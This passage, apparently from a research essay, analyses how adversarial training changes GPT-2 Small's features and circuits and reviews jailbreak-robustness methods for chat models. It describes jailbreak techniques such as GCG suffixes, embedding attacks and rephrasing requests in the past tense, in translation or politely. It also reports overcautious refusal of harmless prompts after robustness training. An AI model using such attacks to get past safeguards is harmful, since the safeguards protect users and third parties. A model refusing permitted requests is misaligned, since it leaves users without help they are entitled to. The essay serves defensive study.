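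The shift is real but modest. Elimadi cites the participation ratio as further support, but it fell only from 3.82 to 3.72, and the copy trained with the weakest attacks had a lower value than the most robust copy. At such low values, the ratio depends mostly on the few largest directions, while the power-law fit leaves out the largest five, so the two measures describe different parts of the spectrum.

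### Measuring a circuit

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat GPT-2 Small as a graph. The nodes are its 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its 12 MLPs, which process each token separately. Each of the 32,491 edges carries the output of one node into another, and a circuit is a subset of these edges.

To test a circuit, Elimadi ran the model on a prompt but replaced everything that passed through the other edges with its value on a corrupted prompt, in which the two names had changed places. If Y is the average logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit with k edges is

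F(k) = [Y(circuit) − Y(corrupted)] / [Y(clean) − Y(corrupted)]

This F is unrelated to the number of effective features. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on clean prompts and −4 on corrupted ones. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 then has a faithfulness of 6.4/8, or 80%. A faithfulness of 50% would mean no preference between the names.

Testing every edge separately is slow, so Elimadi estimated each one's importance with EAP-IG, a method from Hanna and colleagues. EAP-IG multiplies the change in an edge's signal between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient of the loss, averaged over several blends of the two prompts. Elimadi kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores and measured faithfulness at fixed values of k.

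| Edges kept | Share of all edges | Faithfulness, standard | Faithfulness, most robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

To reach 70% faithfulness, the standard model needed 512 edges and the robust model 1,000. Both needed 1,000 to reach 85%. To reach 90%, the robust model still needed 1,000, while the standard model needed 4,000. To reach 95%, the robust model needed 2,000 and the standard model 16,000, about half of the whole graph. Some of the smallest subgraphs did worse than no circuit at all, probably because they included edges that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues had found attention heads in GPT-2 Small that do this.

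### How solid are the edge counts?

The values of k are far apart, so the ratios are rough. The robust model reached 90% somewhere between 512 and 1,000 edges and the standard model somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000, so the true ratio could be anything from 2 to nearly 8. At 2,000 edges, the standard model was only about one point short of 90%.

The eightfold gap at 95% is less reliable, because the robust model's faithfulness fell back to 92% at 4,000 edges and stayed above 95% only from 8,000 onwards. The gap is twofold if faithfulness has to stay above 95% as more edges are added.

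The choice of prompts could also matter. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the prompts and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit each time. When they compared pairs of circuits, on average only 56% of the edges found in at least one circuit were in both. They suggest at least 100 resamples, whereas Elimadi ran one search per model on a single set of 200 prompts. The number of edges may vary less than which edges are found, but Elimadi's experiment doesn't establish this.

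An average can also hide a lot of variation between prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the circuit from Wang and colleagues was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Its measured faithfulness also changed substantially depending on how they removed the edges outside the circuit. Elimadi used one method for every model, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute circuit sizes.

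A more serious possibility is that EAP-IG works better on robust models. When Hanna and colleagues applied it to this task in ordinary GPT-2 Small, faithfulness levelled off at about 60%, while circuits found by testing each edge directly quickly passed 80%. Inaccurate edge scores can therefore create a plateau like the one in Elimadi's standard model. Adversarial training should make the loss change more smoothly as the embeddings change, which could make EAP-IG's gradient-based scores more accurate. The robust model's circuit might then look smaller partly because EAP-IG ranked its edges better. Testing every edge directly in both models would take a lot of computation but would be feasible at this size.

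### Repeats across attacks and text

Elimadi repeated the measurements on all seven copies. The feature counts in the table are averages over three SAEs, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Budget ε, weight w | Rise in loss under attack | Active features | Decay exponent | Year-comparison score | Edges for 90% | Edges for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.642 | 1,601 | 0.923 | 0.671 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
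| 0.05, 0.2 | 0.655 | 1,483 | 0.947 | 0.609 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.075, 0.2 | 0.556 | 1,408 | 0.955 | 0.584 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.10, 0.2 | 0.495 | 1,371 | 0.961 | 0.554 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.05, 0.5 | 0.494 | 1,370 | 0.964 | 0.559 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.075, 0.5 | 0.413 | 1,266 | 0.976 | 0.500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.10, 0.5 | 0.362 | 1,182 | 0.987 | 0.442 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Only the copies with w = 0.2 and ε = 0.05 or 0.075 failed the check for false robustness. All six robust copies had smaller circuits than the standard one at 90% and 95%. The six comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same standard copy and the same prompts. If that copy had an unusually long plateau, all six robust copies would look better by comparison.

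A second pair of models makes such an accident less likely. Elimadi trained a standard and a robust copy on FineWeb, a different collection of web text. The robust model had 1,126 active features, compared with 1,549 in the standard model, and a decay exponent of 0.994, compared with 0.929. Both models again reached 85% faithfulness at 1,000 edges. The robust model reached 90% with 1,000 edges and 95% with 2,000, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000. Still, circuit size may vary between training runs for reasons unrelated to attacks. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that it can fluctuate considerably even during a single run.

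### Why simpler activations didn't always mean smaller circuits

An edge carries everything that one component passes to another. It stays in the circuit whether it carries five useful features or one, so a model can lose many features without losing any edges. Redundancy can also add edges. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that take over when the heads that normally supply the name stop working.

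Sparse activations don't guarantee sparse connections, even when the nodes are features. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of SAEs, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. If 32 features are active on each side, there are 1,024 possible dependencies between them, and ordinary SAE training does nothing to reduce that number. Farnik and colleagues had to add a separate penalty to make the dependencies sparse.

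Constraining the connections directly has a much clearer effect. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on computer code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. For simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall loss. But even a small circuit may be misleading, because the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that the pruning method can find circuits that were not really in the original model.

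Elimadi's feature counts may explain why the robust model's advantage appeared only at high faithfulness. Elimadi estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the logit difference and counted how many of the largest contributors were needed to reach a given share of the total. Half of the total came from 48 features in the standard model and 43 in the robust one, a difference of 10%. The difference grew to 20% for nine-tenths of the total (343 features against 276) and 26% for all active features.

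So both models had a core of similar size, but the standard model had more minor contributors. The edges show a similar pattern. The standard model reached 87% faithfulness with 1,000 edges but needed thousands more for the last few points. Adversarial training may have mainly removed weak contributions, which would matter only when a circuit has to reproduce almost all of the behaviour. This would also fit Elimadi's toy networks, where the weak features disappeared. But the reduction in features doesn't predict the reduction in edges very well. Training against the weakest attacks removed only 7% of the active features, but on this coarse grid it shrank the 95% circuit as much as training against the strongest attacks did.

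### Simplification or lost ability?

The robust copies got worse at comparing years. In this task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The score is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the starting year and earlier ones. The released model scored 0.706, the standard copy 0.671 and the most robust copy 0.442.

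Across the seven copies, the year-comparison score fell with the number of features active on the name prompts, with a correlation of about 0.995. Both follow the strength of the attacks, so the correlation doesn't prove that losing features caused the loss of ability, but it does make it hard to treat the simplification as harmless. A model that has stopped making some distinctions should use fewer features, and the most robust copy used 36% fewer on the year task.

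On the name task, the number of active features fell by a quarter while accuracy barely changed, which is evidence that a model can use fewer features without performing worse. But the preference for the right name may have weakened without reversing, which accuracy would not show. A weaker preference would also affect the circuit sizes, since each circuit's faithfulness is measured against its own model. If the robust model's logit difference were half as large, its 95% circuit would only have to reproduce a preference half as strong. Elimadi excludes the year task from the main circuit comparison for a similar reason.

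Faster spectral decay does not by itself show that a model has lost ability. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked the same exponent through ordinary training. It fell, then rose again as answers to factual questions improved. The low-variance directions were still essential. Keeping only the ten highest-variance directions in a model with a billion parameters reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions from 84% to 23%, while removing those ten left accuracy at 85%.

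Elimadi doesn't report the models' loss on clean text, which would help show how much ability the robust copies lost. A better control would be a standard model with the same clean loss as the robust one, perhaps from an earlier stage of training. If that standard model also had fewer active features and a smaller 95% circuit, lost ability would be the more likely explanation.

### What the experiment says about capacity

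Bereska and colleagues' explanation predicts the fall in active features if GPT-2 Small is short of capacity. This seems likely, since the model predicts each token from about 50,000 possibilities using layers 768 dimensions wide. Even the weakest attacks reduced the number of active features, with no sign of the initial rise that Bereska and colleagues saw in some image classifiers.

But the same results would follow if adversarial training always removed features. Elimadi varied the strength of the attacks and the source of the text, but not the size of the model or the difficulty of its training task. Comparing the name and year tasks doesn't show the effect of training difficulty either, because the models trained on general text and were only tested on those tasks. The SAE results also come from a single layer, and ResNet-18 lost features in some layers and gained them in others.

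Repeating the experiment on larger versions of GPT-2 would directly test the capacity explanation. If it is right, the loss of features should shrink as the model grows, and perhaps turn into a gain. The experiment would need to use F or a similar measure, because an SAE with a fixed number of directions and a fixed average number in use can hide a change in the total number of features. Edge counts would also need care, since circuits tend to be larger in larger models even without adversarial training.

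## What this implies for robustness training on large models

Elimadi attacked GPT-2 Small while it predicted ordinary web text, so everything the model did had to withstand attacks. Developers of chat models usually have the narrower goal of making a model refuse harmful requests even when a user disguises them, while answering everything else as before. Most studies of this training count how often these disguises, called jailbreaks, succeed, and only a few look at what changes inside the model.

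### Attacks on embeddings and activations

One common attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely when appended to the request. Each search takes thousands of runs of the model, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the embeddings instead. They took ten gradient steps and limited the change to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, the same range Elimadi used. Training this way needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains against GCG.

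Their main method minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = −log p(refusal | attacked harmful request) + log p(harmful answer | attacked harmful request) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer. The first two terms make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely under attack. The third term keeps the model from refusing everything.

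Training against attacks on embeddings also protected models from attacks on text, but the same training without attacks did not. Across versions of one model, the losses under the two kinds of attack had a correlation of 0.99, although the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies only four versions. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for this transfer. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes related evidence that training against short suffixes can protect against quadratically longer ones. *MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on embeddings with attacks on text.

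Latent adversarial training attacks activations deeper in the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the residual stream, the running total of activations that each layer reads and adds to. They attacked four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each, and pushed the model towards a specific harmful answer. For the chat model Llama-3-8B, they also attacked the embeddings. This lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, while refusal training without attacks lowered it to 3.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

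### Changing the representation directly

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did not train against attacks at all. They compared the model's activations r_new with the original model's activations r_old on the same text, and minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

on harmful text: ReLU(cosine of the angle between r_old and r_new)

on ordinary text: ‖r_old − r_new‖

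The harmful-text loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, so later layers no longer receive the pattern that led to a harmful answer. The ordinary-text loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their old values. Despite its name, the method doesn't identify circuits of the kind that Elimadi measured. It cut Llama-3-8B's average rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine kinds of attack and undisguised harmful requests, with almost no drop in standard benchmark scores.

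Circuit breakers appeared robust partly because the attacks used to test them were weak. Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and reached a 100% success rate in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

### Newer methods and what they cost

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that earlier methods cover too few of the ways people can phrase a request. A model may withstand an optimised attack on its training requests but fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to generate varied prompts and then attacks the prompts' embeddings.

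*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) changed what the model learns from each attack. Its method (ASD) gives the attacked request to the model and the plain request to a frozen copy of the model. As the model writes its answer, training moves its next-token probabilities towards the copy's. This corrects the model partway through a harmful answer, whereas earlier methods mostly teach it how to begin a refusal.

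They also compared several methods under the same tests. In the table, a harmful request counts as broken if any of several attacks succeeded on it. The safe prompts come from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions, many of which resemble harmful ones. The last column gives the number of different answers among 100,000 responses to undisguised harmful requests.

| Model and training | Requests broken (%) | MMLU (%) | Safe prompts answered (%) | Different answers |
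|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100 | 63.8 | 80.0 | 67,289 |
| Latent adversarial training | 96 | 61.9 | 52.8 | 93,916 |
| Circuit breakers | 98 | 63.6 | 79.2 | 91,614 |
| DAT | 47 | 63.1 | 42.4 | 161 |
| ASD | 8 | 63.3 | 44.0 | 72,999 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 99,699 |
| DAT | 44 | 77.3 | 50.0 | 268 |
| ASD | 14 | 78.2 | 31.2 | 99,981 |
| DAT, then ASD | 1 | 75.5 | 35.2 | 77 |

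The most robust models refuse many harmless requests, but their MMLU scores barely reflect this. The Qwen model trained with ASD refused 68% of harmless prompts that use a word with a second, violent meaning, while the original model refused 8%. One answer described stopping a Python process as inappropriate and then gave the commands for it.

After DAT, a single refusal sentence made up 99.7% of the model's answers. That sentence became much more likely than in the original model, and other refusals became far less likely. ASD made all the tested kinds of refusal somewhat more likely. Since ASD was also more robust than DAT, robustness doesn't require limiting the model to one refusal, which probably results from training on a fixed refusal. The variety of a model's answers is a poor guide to the number of its internal features, because a model could use many features to decide whether to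 refuse and then always write the same sentence.

### What happens to the representation of refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared activations in three versions of Llama 2 7B: the released chat model, one with further training against attacks on its embeddings, and one with further training against attacks on the residual stream at the fourth layer. They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones, subtracted the activations for each pair, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along each principal direction.

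The table also gives approximate participation ratios calculated from these shares. The ratio depends on how the remaining variation is spread, but the possible ranges for the three models don't overlap.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | First direction (%) | Second direction (%) | Both (%) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 49.4 | 4.8 | 54.2 | about 4 |
| Attacks on embeddings | 43.8 | 4.8 | 48.6 | about 5 |
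| Attacks on the residual stream | 54 | 20 | 74 | about 3 |

In the same model, adversarial training with attacks on embeddings spread the differences over slightly more dimensions, while training with attacks on the residual stream concentrated them. The concentrated version is still hard to call simpler, because its second direction grew from about 5% of the variation to 20%, giving the model two prominent directions instead of one.

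The requests in each pair also differed in topic, such as exploiting software versus health tips, so some of the variation outside the leading directions has nothing to do with refusal. If latent training only weakened the representation of topic, the leading directions would account for a larger share of the variation even if the model represented refusal the same way. Pairs matched in topic and phrasing would help rule this out. The released model had no further training, so only the comparison between the two attacked versions isolates the type of attack.

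Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's main refusal direction from its activations. The model trained on embedding attacks still refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the released model and 17% for the model with latent training. The higher rate fits the idea that a more spread-out representation is harder to disable. The gap between 20% and 17% is small enough to be chance, so it is weak evidence that latent training made refusal easier to disable.

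Counting prominent directions may also miss part of the mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies several distinct refusal directions in three chat models. Steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the models refused harmful and harmless requests. A model could therefore gain or lose refusal directions with little visible change in its behaviour.

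### Do cleaner features make a model more robust?

Changing a model's features might also improve its robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared ordinary representations with monosemantic ones, in which each dimension responds to one kind of thing. They trained simple classifiers on a ResNet-18's features to sort photographs into 100 classes. With correct labels, both kinds of features worked about equally well. When 90% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features and 48.1% with monosemantic ones.

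They also proved a version of this for a toy task with two features and one dimension. Storing both features separates the classes better when labels are clean, while storing only one works better when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. For language models, they developed a fine-tuning method that keeps updates sparse. Llama 2 7B had an average harmfulness score of 3.5 after sparse fine-tuning on a sentiment task, compared with 7.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On a second dataset, the scores were almost equal, at 6.0 and 6.1.

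These tests used wrong labels, random noise and small training sets. None of them used an attacker who searches for the worst change to an input, so they don't establish that monosemantic features protect against adversarial examples.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a middle layer of each of six language models, so that later layers received only its reconstruction of the activations. GCG's median success rate fell from 55% to 19%, even though the attacker could compute gradients through the SAE. Sparser SAEs gave more protection. Attacks designed for an unmodified Gemma model succeeded 0.9% of the time against a version whose SAE had about 11 active features per token, and 21.2% of the time against one with 310.

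This is better evidence that using fewer features at a time can make a model harder to attack. But a very sparse SAE also discards much of the original activation, and the protection may come partly from that loss. Saiyed and colleagues found that the drop in ordinary performance depended on the layer.

### Larger models and robustness

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, size made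 no apparent difference.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds of about 1,000 examples each cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attacker put the hostile text near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, but no model was very robust when the text came at the beginning.

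At any given model size, the attacker still had the advantage. If the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the computation used for the attack. This advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage with large enough models, though this extrapolates from classifiers far smaller than today's leading models.

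More recent results also suggest that larger models benefit from adversarial training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, applied latent adversarial training to film-review classifiers with 1.4, 3 and 8 billion parameters. GCG attacks then succeeded 14%, 10% and 2% of the time, respectively. The three models came from different families, so size may not explain the difference.

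None of these experiments counted features. They show that large models can learn to be robust from fewer examples, but this could happen whether the models gain or lose features.

### What counts as the task?

To apply the capacity explanation, we have to compare a model's capacity with the demands of its task. An image classifier's task is fairly clear because it has a fixed list of classes. A language model has no such list, and the explanation predicts different things depending on which task we choose.

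| Task that must withstand attacks | Capacity for it | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting any text | Probably short | Fewer features overall |
| Refusing a fixed set of harmful requests | Probably ample | More features for recognising these requests |
| Refusing harmful requests in any wording while answering safe ones | Unknown | Unclear |

A model may therefore lose features overall while gaining them in the narrow part that handles refusal. But if we chose the task after seeing the result, this explanation could fit almost any result.

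The best evidence for an overall loss is the fall in active features in GPT-2 Small. But most refusal training applies attacks only to harmful requests and includes a term that preserves behaviour on everything else. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues left out that term in a short test on Llama-3-8B, the model answered none of the safe prompts, compared with 76% when they kept it. With the attacks limited and the term included, the model is under much less pressure to lose features on ordinary text. The small changes in MMLU are consistent with this, although a multiple-choice score doesn't measure how many features a model uses.

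A model that refuses harmless questions may have lost something more local, such as the distinction between killing a person and killing a computer process, which the task requires. Or it may still represent the distinction but refuse at a lower threshold for apparent harm. One could test this by training a simple classifier on the activations to separate the two kinds of request, before and after adversarial training. If the classifier worked equally well both times, the model would have kept the distinction but stopped acting on it.

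The evidence for growth in the narrow part is mixed. The larger second direction after latent training and the wider spread after embedding attacks both suggest growth, but the overall concentration after latent training suggests the opposite. These are also measures of linear dimension, whereas the prediction is about features.

There is better evidence that narrow tasks leave spare capacity. Howe and colleagues made even a model with 7.6 million parameters robust on spam detection, so one with seven billion has almost a thousand times the parameters the task needs. In another study, He and colleagues froze an eight-billion-parameter film-review classifier and trained only a small edit to its activations. The edit had 0.0066% as many parameters as the model, enough to adjust about 64 of the 4,096 dimensions in one layer, and it cut GCG's success rate from 97% to 15%. But the frozen model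 supplied all the features available to the edit, so the result doesn't establish how many of them robust classification uses.

Refusal is harder than spam detection if it has to cover every wording. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if asked politely. The same change in phrasing got it to answer harmful requests. Its training requests were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands. That takes very few features, and training on more varied requests may add some simply because the task is harder. A comparison between narrow and broad refusal training would therefore need to vary the requests and the attack one at a time.

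### Measuring a model before and after

The experiments so far suggest a procedure for finding out what robustness training does to a large model's features.

1. **Train a control.** Start two copies from the same weights and train them on the same text in the same order, with attacks in only one of them. Repeat this with several random seeds.

2. **Check the robustness with unfamiliar attacks.** The models with latent training and circuit breakers did well in their original tests, but in the later comparison at least one attack succeeded on nearly every request. If the training didn't make a model robust, its features can't reveal what robustness does.

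3. **Fit matched SAEs at early, middle and late layers.** Give them the same size, sparsity and training text, rescale the activations to a common length, and use at least three seeds. Then calculate the number of effective features, F, separately for ordinary text, harmful requests and safe requests that look harmful. A single total could hide growth in one part and loss in another. Repeating the count with larger SAEs would show whether their size limits the result.

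4. **Add a measure that needs no SAE.** Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny changes to an input can alter which concepts an SAE appears to detect while hardly affecting the model's own activations. A change in F on attacked text may therefore come from the SAE. The participation ratio and the rate at which variance falls across principal components provide a check, preferably on clean text as well.

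5. **Test the abilities that the model should have kept.** Elimadi required at least 90% accuracy on the name task from the standard model and 85% from the robust ones before comparing their circuits. A chat model also needs tests with harmless requests in its normal chat format. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks often omit this format, so a model can score well on them while refusing most of what users ask.

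6. **Measure circuits at several levels of faithfulness.** Do this for refusal and for at least one ordinary task, since the level changed the result in GPT-2 Small. It also helps to remove components together, to allow for backups.

To test the capacity explanation, researchers would need to repeat these experiments on a family of models that differ mainly in size. The Pythia models are a natural choice for classification, because Howe and colleagues have shown that adversarial training works on them across a more than thousandfold range of sizes. Researchers would also need to choose the task and a measure of its difficulty before counting any features. One such measure is the size of the smallest model that becomes robust on the task.

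The explanation predicts that training on a narrow set of refusals will start adding features at a much smaller model size than training against attacks on all text. If the largest models still lost features on the narrow task, while staying robust and answering safe requests as well as the control, spare capacity would not be enough to make representations richer.
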